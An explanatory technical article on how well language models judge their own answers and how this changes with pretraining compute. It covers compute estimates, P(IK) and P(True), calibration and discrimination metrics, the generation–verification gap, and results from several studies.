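# How language models' ability to check their own answers changes with pretraining compute

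## What is a language model doing when it checks its own answer?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It can write an answer to a question by picking one piece after another, and the answer may be wrong. A user can then ask the same model whether the answer is correct. Self-verification is a model's judgment of its own answer's correctness. Researchers have studied how well models do this, and in particular whether models trained with more computation do it better.

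### Pretraining and its compute

The pieces of text are called tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. A model uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn the tokens it has received into probabilities for the next one. Its parameters are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of each token that came next, without anyone marking answers as right or wrong. The training loss measures the remaining error as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token.

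Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a short way to estimate it. Running the model forward over one token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations. Working backward to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

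C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models, the smallest of which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. The paper also reports 184,320 hours of chip time for the model, which allows a rough check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the other usual estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that peak actually reached. In an example for the same type of chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, half of which is achieved. Those values give about 10^23 FLOPs for the Llama model, within a fifth of the first figure.

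That is a small run by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) cites New York Times figures that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, more than ten thousand times the Llama figure. Because the range is so wide, researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

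The formula is an approximation that suits dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. It leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which Kaplan and colleagues found to be a small part of the total for models like theirs. Studies also differ in which parameters they count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables that turn vocabulary and word positions into numbers, while Chinchilla, a later scaling study, included them.

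The product N × D does not show how developers divided compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A model with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens would have taken 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, the same as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but there is no reason to expect the two to behave alike. Every Llama 2 model was trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises within the family only because the models get bigger, reaching about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs for the 70-billion-parameter version. A trend with compute across such a family is equally a trend with model size.

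More pretraining compute most directly improves a model's prediction of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers divide a compute budget in the best proportions, the loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Pretraining does not optimise a model's ability to judge its own answers, so any improvement in that ability has to come as a by-product.

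### From probabilities to an answer

Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and so continues whatever document it is given. Given a quiz question, a base model may continue with an answer or with four more questions, since many web pages are lists of quiz questions. Post-training is any later training, usually to turn the model into an assistant. To make Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on example responses and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of response that people prefer. Post-training changes the probabilities that a model assigns, including those it assigns to verdicts on its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the main studies of self-verification and compute, therefore uses base models in its main experiments.

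To get an answer from either kind of model, a program has to choose tokens using the probabilities. It can always take the most likely token, which gives the same answer every time. It can also sample, which means drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability, adding it to the text, and repeating. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program draws the most likely token more often and the least likely one only rarely.

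Sampling at temperature 1 shows the model's own distribution of answers to a question. A model asked the same question thirty times may answer correctly twenty times, so it has a success rate on that single question. Much of the research on self-verification depends on comparing this rate with the model's judgment.

A few-shot prompt makes a base model less likely to drift away from the question. The researcher puts several solved examples before the question, all in the same layout, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in that layout. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) placed ten trivia questions with their answers before each new one. They did this mainly to get answers in the right format, because they graded them by comparing strings of text. The examples don't change the model's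 parameters; they are only text for it to continue. For school mathematics problems, the ten examples also included worked reasoning, so the model wrote out steps before its final number. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, gives the model more computation before it produces an answer, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next.

### One question, checked in three ways

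Kadavath and colleagues use the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" in their prompts and list five "brainstormed" answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. Jefferson is correct. If a model had produced those five answers by sampling, it could check itself at three points.

A model can also estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that it will answer a question correctly. This estimate is called P(IK), for "I know". If a model gives the correct answer, Jefferson, in two samples out of five, a good value would be near 0.4. Base models have no built-in output for this number, so Kadavath and colleagues added a small one and trained it together with the rest of the model. They sampled thirty of the model's own answers to each training question. If twenty were right, they added the question to the training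 data twenty times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". Each model thus learned from its own successes and failures, although it could also do fairly well by learning which questions are hard for everybody.

The second check, P(True), requires a proposed answer and is the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. The researcher writes out the question, puts "James Monroe" beneath it as the proposed answer, asks whether that is (A) True or (B) False, and ends the prompt where the letter should come. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, as it does for any prompt, and the probability of (A) is P(True). In one variant, the prompt also lists the other sampled answers, here Jefferson and Adams, for comparison. In another, the model writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten.

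A language model checks its own answer by processing a new piece of text that contains the answer, using the same parameters that produced it. This procedure does not involve inspecting the model's internals or using a memory of having answered. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own earlier tokens from tokens that someone else supplied. If checking its own answers differs from checking someone else's, the difference lies in which answers it is given to check.

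In the third check, the model samples many answers and scores each one, and a program keeps the best. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question, had the model judge each answer once, and kept those whose scores passed a threshold or came near the top of the batch. They also tried a knockout tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. In the presidential example, two of the five answers, or 40%, are correct. If the program keeps both Jeffersons and John Adams, the share rises to 67%, and if it keeps only the Jeffersons, it rises to 100%. If all five answers had been Monroe, selection could not have helped because there would have been no correct answer to keep.

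A model can succeed at one of these checks and fail at another. It might assign 0.4 to every one of the five answers, which would state its odds on this question exactly but would not help pick out Jefferson. A program can also sometimes pick the right answer without any verdict from the model, by taking the most common answer. Here that is Jefferson, with two votes against one for each of the others. So a correct final choice does not by itself show that a model can judge answers.

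### Is judging easier than answering?

Many people's first guess is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, since a person who cannot recall a name will often recognise it at once. This may also be true of a language model. It may have read many sentences that start with Jefferson and go on to his presidency, but few that start with "the third president" and go on to name Jefferson. When the answer being checked already contains his name, the model can use the connection it learned better. Checking also avoids some of the difficulty of wording. An open question has many acceptable answers (Kadavath and colleagues give "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president"), and the model's probability is spread across all of them, whereas a verdict needs only one token.

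For some problems, there is also a mathematical reason why checking is easier than solving. Solving a sudoku requires search, because a digit that looks fine now may lead to a contradiction ten cells later. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains every digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. For the 4 by 4 puzzles that Song and colleagues used, this means checking twelve groups of four digits. Checking time grows modestly with the size of the grid, but sudoku in its general form is NP-hard, and no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. A language model benefits from this difference only if it can carry out the checking procedure without mistakes, and it may find a short procedure it has rarely seen harder than a long one it has seen often.

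The case against the intuition is strongest for facts. Suppose the model said Monroe because its training text left it with a mistaken association, or with none. The same parameters then produce the verdict, so the problem that caused the error also keeps the model from detecting it. Song and colleagues reason similarly about trivia. They argue that whether a model can give the correct answer depends on whether it picked up the fact in training, and that a second look adds little if it did not. One can recheck a sudoku grid for repeated digits, but the words "James Monroe" contain nothing comparable to check.

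On every kind of task, a model may also find its own mistakes harder to reject than wrong options that somebody else wrote. Its mistakes are the wrong answers to which it gave enough probability to write them down, so, as Kadavath and colleagues suggest, they may lie close to the boundary of what it would accept as valid. The mistakes also change as models improve. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that is already 99% accurate on a task, whose few remaining errors are probably subtle. A larger model is therefore better at judging answers, but its own answers are harder to fault, and it takes experiments to find out whether the ability or the difficulty grows faster.

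### Why the dependence on scale matters

Much of the training after pretraining depends on judging which answers are good. Human labels are expensive, and Song and colleagues note that they may offer little guidance in areas where models outperform people. A stronger model can grade the answers instead, but the strongest model would have to grade its own. If its grades are better than chance, developers can generate many answers, keep the ones it grades as good, and train it on those. Kadavath and colleagues also hoped that self-evaluation could help models supervise themselves and each other, and they regarded a model's ability to tell what it does and does not know as a precondition for honesty.

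The same loop can do harm, because a model that marks its own confident errors as correct will make them more confidently after training on them. The method's usefulness depends on how good the model's verdicts are, and its future depends on how those verdicts change with scale. Larger models would need relatively less human checking if judging improved faster than answering, but if it improved more slowly, people would have to do more of the checking just as the answers became harder to check.

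The question is whether self-verification improves as pretraining compute grows. An apparent gain might come from how researchers score the verdicts or word the request for them. A real gain on arithmetic might not carry over to trivia or puzzles. Even if the improvement were real and general, it would be unclear how much of it the compute caused, because developers who use more compute usually also change the size of the model, the amount of training text and often the quality of that text.

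## How is self-verification measured?

Suppose a model answers a few thousand questions and assigns a P(True) to each answer, and a researcher grades the answers. Each answer then has a score p, which is its P(True), and a mark c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers reduce these pairs to a single number in several ways, and which of two models rates as better at checking its own answers can depend on the method used.

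### Are the probabilities right?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 0.7 to a large group of answers, about 70% of them are correct. To measure departures from this, Kadavath and colleagues sort the scores into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. If x_i is the mean score in bin i and y_i is the share of its answers that are correct, the expected calibration error is

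ECE = (1/10) × Σ |y_i − x_i|.

They also report a version that takes the square root of the average squared difference, which gives more weight to bins with large errors. In both versions, errors inside a bin can cancel, so a model that is overconfident about history and underconfident about geography may look well calibrated overall.

A model can also be well calibrated without telling one answer from another. For example, a score of 0.4 for all five answers about the third president would be perfectly calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is knowing the average error rate, from discrimination, which is knowing which answers are wrong.

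The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared distance between score and mark over N answers:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − c_i)².

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant P(True) of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The score also depends on how often the model is right, so it overstates the self-verification ability of a weak model that fails nearly every question and assigns a P(True) near zero to every answer.

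P(IK) is assigned to a question rather than to a particular answer, so scoring it requires a label for the question. For these scores, Kadavath and colleagues label a question as known (1) if more than half of the model's sampled answers to it are correct, and as unknown (0) otherwise. This rounding discards the exact fraction of correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives it a P(IK) of 0.6, its estimate is ideal, but its squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

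### Do correct answers score higher than wrong ones?

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and call their scores p₊ and p₋. Then

AUROC = Pr(p₊ > p₋) + ½ × Pr(p₊ = p₋).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out how to draw the curve. Accept every answer whose score is at least some threshold τ, and compute two rates:

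TPR(τ) = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers,

FPR(τ) = incorrect answers accepted ÷ all incorrect answers.

These are the true and false positive rates. As τ decreases, both rise from 0 to 1, and AUROC is the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the confidence that models report in words is often on the wrong scale. However, AUROC is a poor guide to how a filter would work in practice, and a filter can discard many correct answers even when AUROC is fairly high. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts typical values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71 has to discard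 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to discard about 28%.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore also report something closer to use, the accuracy among answers with P(True) above 0.5:

Pr(c = 1 | p > 0.5).

One measure compares the accuracy of the answers that a model scores above 0.5 with the accuracy of all its answers. This measure depends on the scores' values as well as their order. A 52-billion-parameter model tested with a fixed prompt scored almost all its arithmetic answers above 0.5, so a filter at 0.5 removes hardly any of them, however well the scores are ordered. The measure also ignores correct answers that the filter rejects. A model that accepted only one answer out of a thousand would get 100% on this measure if that answer was right.

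Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, take the same comparison as a subtraction and call it verifier gain:

Gain = Pr(c = 1 | accepted) − Pr(c = 1).

Lu and colleagues use verifiers that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so there is no threshold to choose. The researchers prefer verifier gain to the accuracy of the verdicts, because a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and approves all its answers gives verdicts that are 90% accurate but don't improve its results. They intended verifier gain to predict the improvement from rejection sampling, in which a program draws answers until the verifier accepts one. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing three to ten attempts at each problem. Predicted and actual gains were correlated, considerably more strongly at ten attempts than at three.

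### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

All of these measures can pool answers to different questions, which mixes two abilities. The first, across-question discrimination, is telling questions the model answers well from questions it answers badly. The second, within-question discrimination, is telling right answers from wrong ones for the same question.

An invented example, similar to one in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much they can differ. A model answers each of two questions ten times. It gets eight answers right on the first question and two on the second, so its accuracy is 50%.

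Verifier A accepts every answer to the first question and rejects every answer to the second. Eight of the ten accepted answers are correct, which raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, a verifier gain of 30 points. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 64 pairs and ties in 32, so counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (64 + 16) ÷ 100 = 0.80. But verifier A gives all answers to the same question the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

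On both questions, Verifier B accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Ten of the fifteen answers it accepts are correct, so accuracy among accepted answers is 67% and the verifier gain is 17 points. Its pooled AUROC is 0.75. Verifier B scores worse than the other verifier on all of these pooled measures, although only Verifier B can help to choose an answer.

A program could use verifier A to decline the second question or pass it to a stronger model, but not to improve its answer to either question by sampling again. Rejection sampling would accept the first answer to question one, which is right 80% of the time, and reject every answer to question two. Lu and colleagues' program keeps its last attempt when all attempts are rejected, and here that attempt would be right 20% of the time. Average accuracy would therefore stay at 50%, instead of rising to the 80% given by the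 pooled calculation. Verifier gain is an exact forecast for a single question, but it is too high for a whole dataset when the verifier mostly accepts answers to easy questions.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that this matters with real models. They proposed a measure called within-question discrimination, which uses only pairs made of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question:

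WQD = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all such pairs.

In "Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs", nine post-trained models answered questions from four reasoning benchmarks and rated their own answers, and the ratings were used as weights in a vote among the answers. The best-calibrated ratings came from asking each model to write 0 or 1, with a calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling. Those ratings were also the least useful for voting. With ten answers to a question, the weighted vote needed only 10% fewer samples than an ordinary majority vote would need for the same accuracy. P(True), the probability the model assigns to writing 1, had a larger calibration error of 0.030 but reduced the samples needed by 46%. The four rating methods tested had the same order on usefulness as on within-question discrimination (WQD), which is how often a correct answer gets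 a higher rating than a wrong answer to the same question. WQD ranged from 52.2% for the written 0 or 1 to 62.3% for P(True), which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities on the same answers, using five reasoning models and four scores based on the probabilities a model assigned while writing. The models were therefore not judging finished answers. To compare answers to the same question, they computed AUROC for each question that had both correct and incorrect answers, then averaged the results. To compare questions, they took pairs and counted how often the question that the model answered correctly more often also had the higher mean score. In all twenty combinations of model and score, the scores separated questions better than they separated answers to the same question. GPT-OSS-20B was near chance within questions on all four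 scores, though its scores still carried some information about which questions it would get right.

A model could get a high pooled AUROC for P(True) largely by recognising hard questions. P(IK) can measure only this ability, because it assigns the same probability to every answer to a question.

### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues built their measure to capture how much a model could improve by selecting among its own answers. Let x be a question drawn from a task's distribution μ, and f(y | x) the probability that model f gives answer y to it. The utility u(x, y) is the true quality of the answer, somewhere between U_min and U_max. In their mathematics experiments it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's expected utility is

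J(f) = E_{x∼μ} E_{y∼f(·|x)} [u(x, y)],

where E stands for an average. With marks of 0 and 1, this is the model's accuracy.

When there is no answer key, a verifier model g provides a substitute score, the proxy utility û_g(x, y). One way to compute it is to ask g for a one-word verdict and divide the probability of "Correct" by the combined probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect". Another is to have g write out its reasoning and then give a score out of ten. The proxy utility is then g's average score, which Song and colleagues estimate from a single score to save computation.

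A weight function w then turns each score into a weight of zero or more. To filter answers at a threshold τ, set w(s) = 1 if s is at least τ and w(s) = 0 otherwise. A gentler choice is w(s) = exp(s/β), which favours high-scoring answers without excluding any. It corresponds to reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the weights, and rescaling them to add up to one, gives the reweighted distribution:

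f[w(û_g)](y | x) = f(y | x) × w(û_g(x, y)) ÷ Σ_y′ f(y′ | x) × w(û_g(x, y′)).

The generation–verification gap is the difference this makes to expected utility:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

In self-verification, f and g are the same model, so the notation shortens to gap(f). Song and colleagues illustrate the gap with a math problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers give the correct $10. The verifier accepts two of those three and one wrong answer, which adds a bonus that isn't in the problem. Accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the three accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

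The sum in the reweighted distribution runs over answers to the same question, and this is why across-question discrimination earns nothing. If a verifier gives every answer to a question the same positive weight, the weight cancels. A little algebra makes the point general. On any one question,

gap = E[w × u] ÷ E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u) ÷ E[w],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if correct answers tend to get larger weights than wrong ones and zero if the weights don't vary. Song and colleagues note that a positive correlation on every question guarantees a positive gap.

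Verifier A's gap is zero on the first question. On the second, all its weights are zero, so the reweighted distribution is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If we keep the original answers, as in the resampling example, the gap is zero there too. Verifier B raises accuracy from 80% to 8/9, or 88.9%, on the first question and from 20% to 2/6, or 33.3%, on the second. Its gap is the average of these two gains, 8.9 and 13.3 points, which is 11.1 points.

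The gap depends on the weight function, sometimes heavily. Song and colleagues tested Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model with one-word verdicts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its gap was −5.6 points when they kept about the top fifth of answers to each question, and +2.4 points when they kept every answer scoring at least 0.7. Calibration affects the gap only through the threshold, and the number of correct answers the filter discards does not affect it.

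### The relative gap

An accurate model has little left to gain, so Song and colleagues divide the gap on each question by the room for improvement there, and average afterwards:

gap_rel(f, g) = E_{x∼μ} [ (E_{y∼f[w(û_g)](·|x)}[u(x, y)] − E_{y∼f(·|x)}[u(x, y)]) ÷ (U_max − E_{y∼f(·|x)}[u(x, y)]) ].

When marks are either 0 or 1, the relative gap is the average over questions of (b − a) ÷ (1 − a), where a is the accuracy on a question before filtering and b is the accuracy after it. Accuracy on the babysitting question was 60% before filtering, 40 points below the maximum, and rose by 6.7 points, so its relative gap is 17%.

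Verifier B gained 8.9 of a possible 20 points on the first question (44%) and 13.3 of a possible 80 on the second (17%). Its relative gap is the average of the two percentages, about 31%. Verifier B accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers on both questions, so the percentages differ only because the initial accuracy of the answers differed.

| Measure (invented example) | Verifier A | Verifier B |
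|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Brier score, reading verdicts as 1 or 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 80% | 67% |
| Verifier gain | 30 points | 17 points |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC within each question | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0 points | 11 points |
| Relative gap | 0% | 31% |

The relative gap is undefined when every sampled answer is correct, because both the gain and the room for improvement are zero. Song and colleagues state no rule for such questions. In the example, adding a third question with all ten answers correct would leave verifier B's relative gap at 31% if the researcher excluded that question, but lower it to 20% if the researcher counted it as zero. Larger models get every sampled answer right on more questions, so this choice could change the slope of a trend with compute.

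Their GSM8K tables suggest that they may have avoided the problem for one-word verdicts. For the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi models, the relative gaps for these verdicts match, to within rounding, the average gap divided by one minus the average accuracy. This is a ratio of two averages rather than the average of ratios in the definition. A question with only correct answers adds nothing to its numerator or denominator. For verifier B, this calculation gives 11.1 ÷ 50, or 22%, while the definition gives 31%. The relative gaps for verdicts with written reasoning do not match this calculation, so part of any difference between the two formats in those tables may come from how the gaps were calculated.

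The relative gap also can't exceed 100% on any question, but it can fall far below −100%. If 127 of 128 answers are correct and the filter keeps only the wrong one, the relative gap on that question is −12,700%. Something similar probably happened when Song and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on sudoku. The model solved 1.6% of puzzles on average and its gap was only −0.84 points, but its relative gap was −36%. By definition, the average can be that low only if, for at least one puzzle, more than 95% of the model's samples were correct and the filter threw out many of them. A few questions can therefore dominate the average when a model is otherwise weak.

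Other researchers use the name "generation–verification gap" for different quantities. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a gap exists whenever the answer selected from several candidates is right more often than a single sample. The answer can be selected by majority vote, so a model can have a positive gap without judging anything. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mainly compares how well a model answers factual questions with how well it judges statements that a user might put to it. Its verification score credits only accuracy beyond what a model could achieve by always giving the more likely verdict. If 10% of the statements are false, a model has to be more than 90% accurate to get any credit. Neither quantity is comparable with the percentages that Song and colleagues plot against compute.

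## Do larger models judge their own proposed answers better?

The claim that self-verification improves with scale goes back to the P(True) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues. They pretrained four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, on 850 billion tokens each. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, pretraining compute ranged from about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs for the smallest model to about 2.7 × 10^23 for the largest, a 65-fold increase.

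As with Llama 2, every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so these experiments can't separate the effect of compute from that of size. The number of training tokens per parameter also falls, from about 1,000 in the smallest model to about 16 in the largest.

### The P(True) experiments

The models answered five kinds of question. TriviaQA questions test factual knowledge, and in Lambada the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. The arithmetic problems range from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596. GSM8K problems need several steps of written reasoning, and in HumanEval the model writes a short Python function that matches a description.

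Each model sampled answers at temperature 1 and then judged them with the same True/False question as in the presidential example. For GSM8K, it judged the whole written solution, not just the final number. The prompt began with worked examples of such judgments, and most versions also listed five of the model's own samples. The researchers graded each answer against a key or, for code, by running tests on the function, and then compared the grades with the P(True) values.

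Larger models judged their own answers better on almost every task by most measures, including AUROC. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This gap in accuracy also grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that verification improves faster than generation as models grow.

### Does verification improve faster than generation?

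The widening difference is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let a be the model's overall accuracy, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of its correct and incorrect answers that score above 0.5. The accuracy among accepted answers is then

a × TPR ÷ (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

Take an invented verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and suppose that it never gets any better. Only the accuracy of the answers changes:

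| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points |

As accuracy rises from 2% to 40%, the difference grows more than eightfold, even though the verifier has not changed. The smaller Anthropic models got almost every question wrong in arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, so some of the widening on those tasks would have happened without a better verifier. Above about 41% accuracy, an unchanged verifier would give a shrinking difference, so widening in that range is much better evidence that the verifier improved.

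AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct. It also rose with model size, which is the stronger result. A larger model's mistakes should be harder to spot, and when Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, those from smaller models were indeed always easier to judge. So the larger models' judgment improved by more than enough to make up for their own answers being harder to judge.

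Whether self-verification improves "faster" than generation depends partly on how "faster" is defined, because accuracy and AUROC have different scales. A rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 is not the same amount of progress as a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. The experiments support the more modest claim that self-verification and the answers improve at the same time.

Even this may partly reflect discrimination between questions, because the AUROC is pooled across them. The arithmetic set mixes one-digit sums with three-digit multiplication, so a model could score well by giving a low P(True) to every long multiplication. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* that a confidence estimate can be well calibrated by tracking question difficulty, even if it contains no information about what the particular model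 knows.

### Why the Brier score misleads

On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, Brier scores don't improve with model size the way AUROC does, which seems to contradict the other results. Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to the small models' very low accuracy.

A small model can get a better Brier score than a larger one without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If a model always gives a P(True) of 0, its squared error is 1 on each correct answer and 0 on each wrong one, so its Brier score equals the share of its answers that are correct. A model that solves 2% of coding problems can therefore get an excellent score of 0.02 by rejecting everything. Suppose a larger model solves half the problems. Rejecting everything would give it 0.50, and the best constant P(True), 0.5, would give it 0.25. If it judged its answers well enough to score 0.15, it would still appear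 far worse than the small model, which gave every answer the same P(True).

In general the best constant is a itself, which gives a Brier score of a × (1 − a). A fairer comparison across sizes asks how far each model gets below its own constant:

improvement = 1 − B ÷ (a × (1 − a)).

This is about −0.02 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one. Calibration similarly makes the small models look better than they are on these tasks.

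### Is the verdict better than the likelihood?

A model already assigns a probability to an answer when it writes it. If that probability separates right answers from wrong ones as well as P(True) does, there is little reason to also ask the model whether its answer is correct, and an improvement in P(True) with model size might only reflect better probabilities in general.

In one separate test, Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question to estimate entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread across answers. Low entropy should suggest that the model knows the answer. On HumanEval, however, entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because the larger ones often wrote many different programs that all worked. Judging a single program avoids this problem. But the entropy test was about which questions a model can answer, so its results can't be compared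 directly with those for P(True).

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made a direct comparison using two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of hard science questions, while TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The models did not write answers. Phalod had each model assign a probability to the text of every option, in two ways. If an option consists of tokens t_1 to t_L, its summed log-likelihood is

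s_sum = Σ log p(t_j | question and earlier tokens),

and its average log-likelihood is s_sum ÷ L. The sum penalises long options, since each further token can only lower it, and the average corrects for length. In either case, a program converts the options' scores into probabilities that add up to one, takes the highest as the model's answer, and uses its probability as the confidence.

For self-verification, the same model then judged the option with the best average, and its confidence was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The AUROCs were:

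| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
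| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

For the larger Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, P(True) has an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the average likelihood, which is hardly better than guessing. P(True)'s advantage over the summed likelihood is 0.133, but the sum sometimes selects a different option, so the two scores don't always apply to the same answers. These comparisons are between scores from one model, so they don't show the effect of model size.

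P(True) helps much less on TruthfulQA. The larger Qwen model's score rises only from 0.593 to 0.667, still below the 0.742 from summed likelihood. TinyLlama's score falls to 0.363, well below chance, so it usually gave its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. The score of the distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, falls from 0.614 to 0.494.

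The choice of confidence measure makes a large practical difference. Suppose a user accepts an error rate of 10% and lets the larger Qwen model answer only the questions on which it is most confident. On ARC-Challenge, the model can answer 46% of the questions with P(True), 33% with the summed likelihood and 1% with the average. On TruthfulQA, even with an error rate of 20%, it can answer about 1% with P(True) and 35% with the summed likelihood.

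Only the two Qwen models allow a comparison of sizes within a family. On ARC-Challenge, the larger model seems to have improved at judging specifically, because AUROC rises from 0.765 to 0.886 for P(True), half as much for the summed likelihood, and not at all for the average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rises by 0.119 for P(True) and 0.108 for the summed likelihood. When the request for a verdict is worded slightly differently, the gain for P(True) is only 0.045. The larger model's probabilities have improved on TruthfulQA, and its verdicts may reflect only that improvement.

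Phalod's results also show the Brier problem in practice. The lowest Brier score in the study, 0.194, came from TinyLlama's average likelihood on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama was right 26.5% of the time, so assigning that probability to every answer would have scored 0.195. P(True) from the larger Qwen model on ARC-Challenge had an AUROC of 0.886 but a Brier score of 0.238, and a constant probability would have scored 0.240. It ranked the answers in nearly the right order, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was barely better than the constant's.

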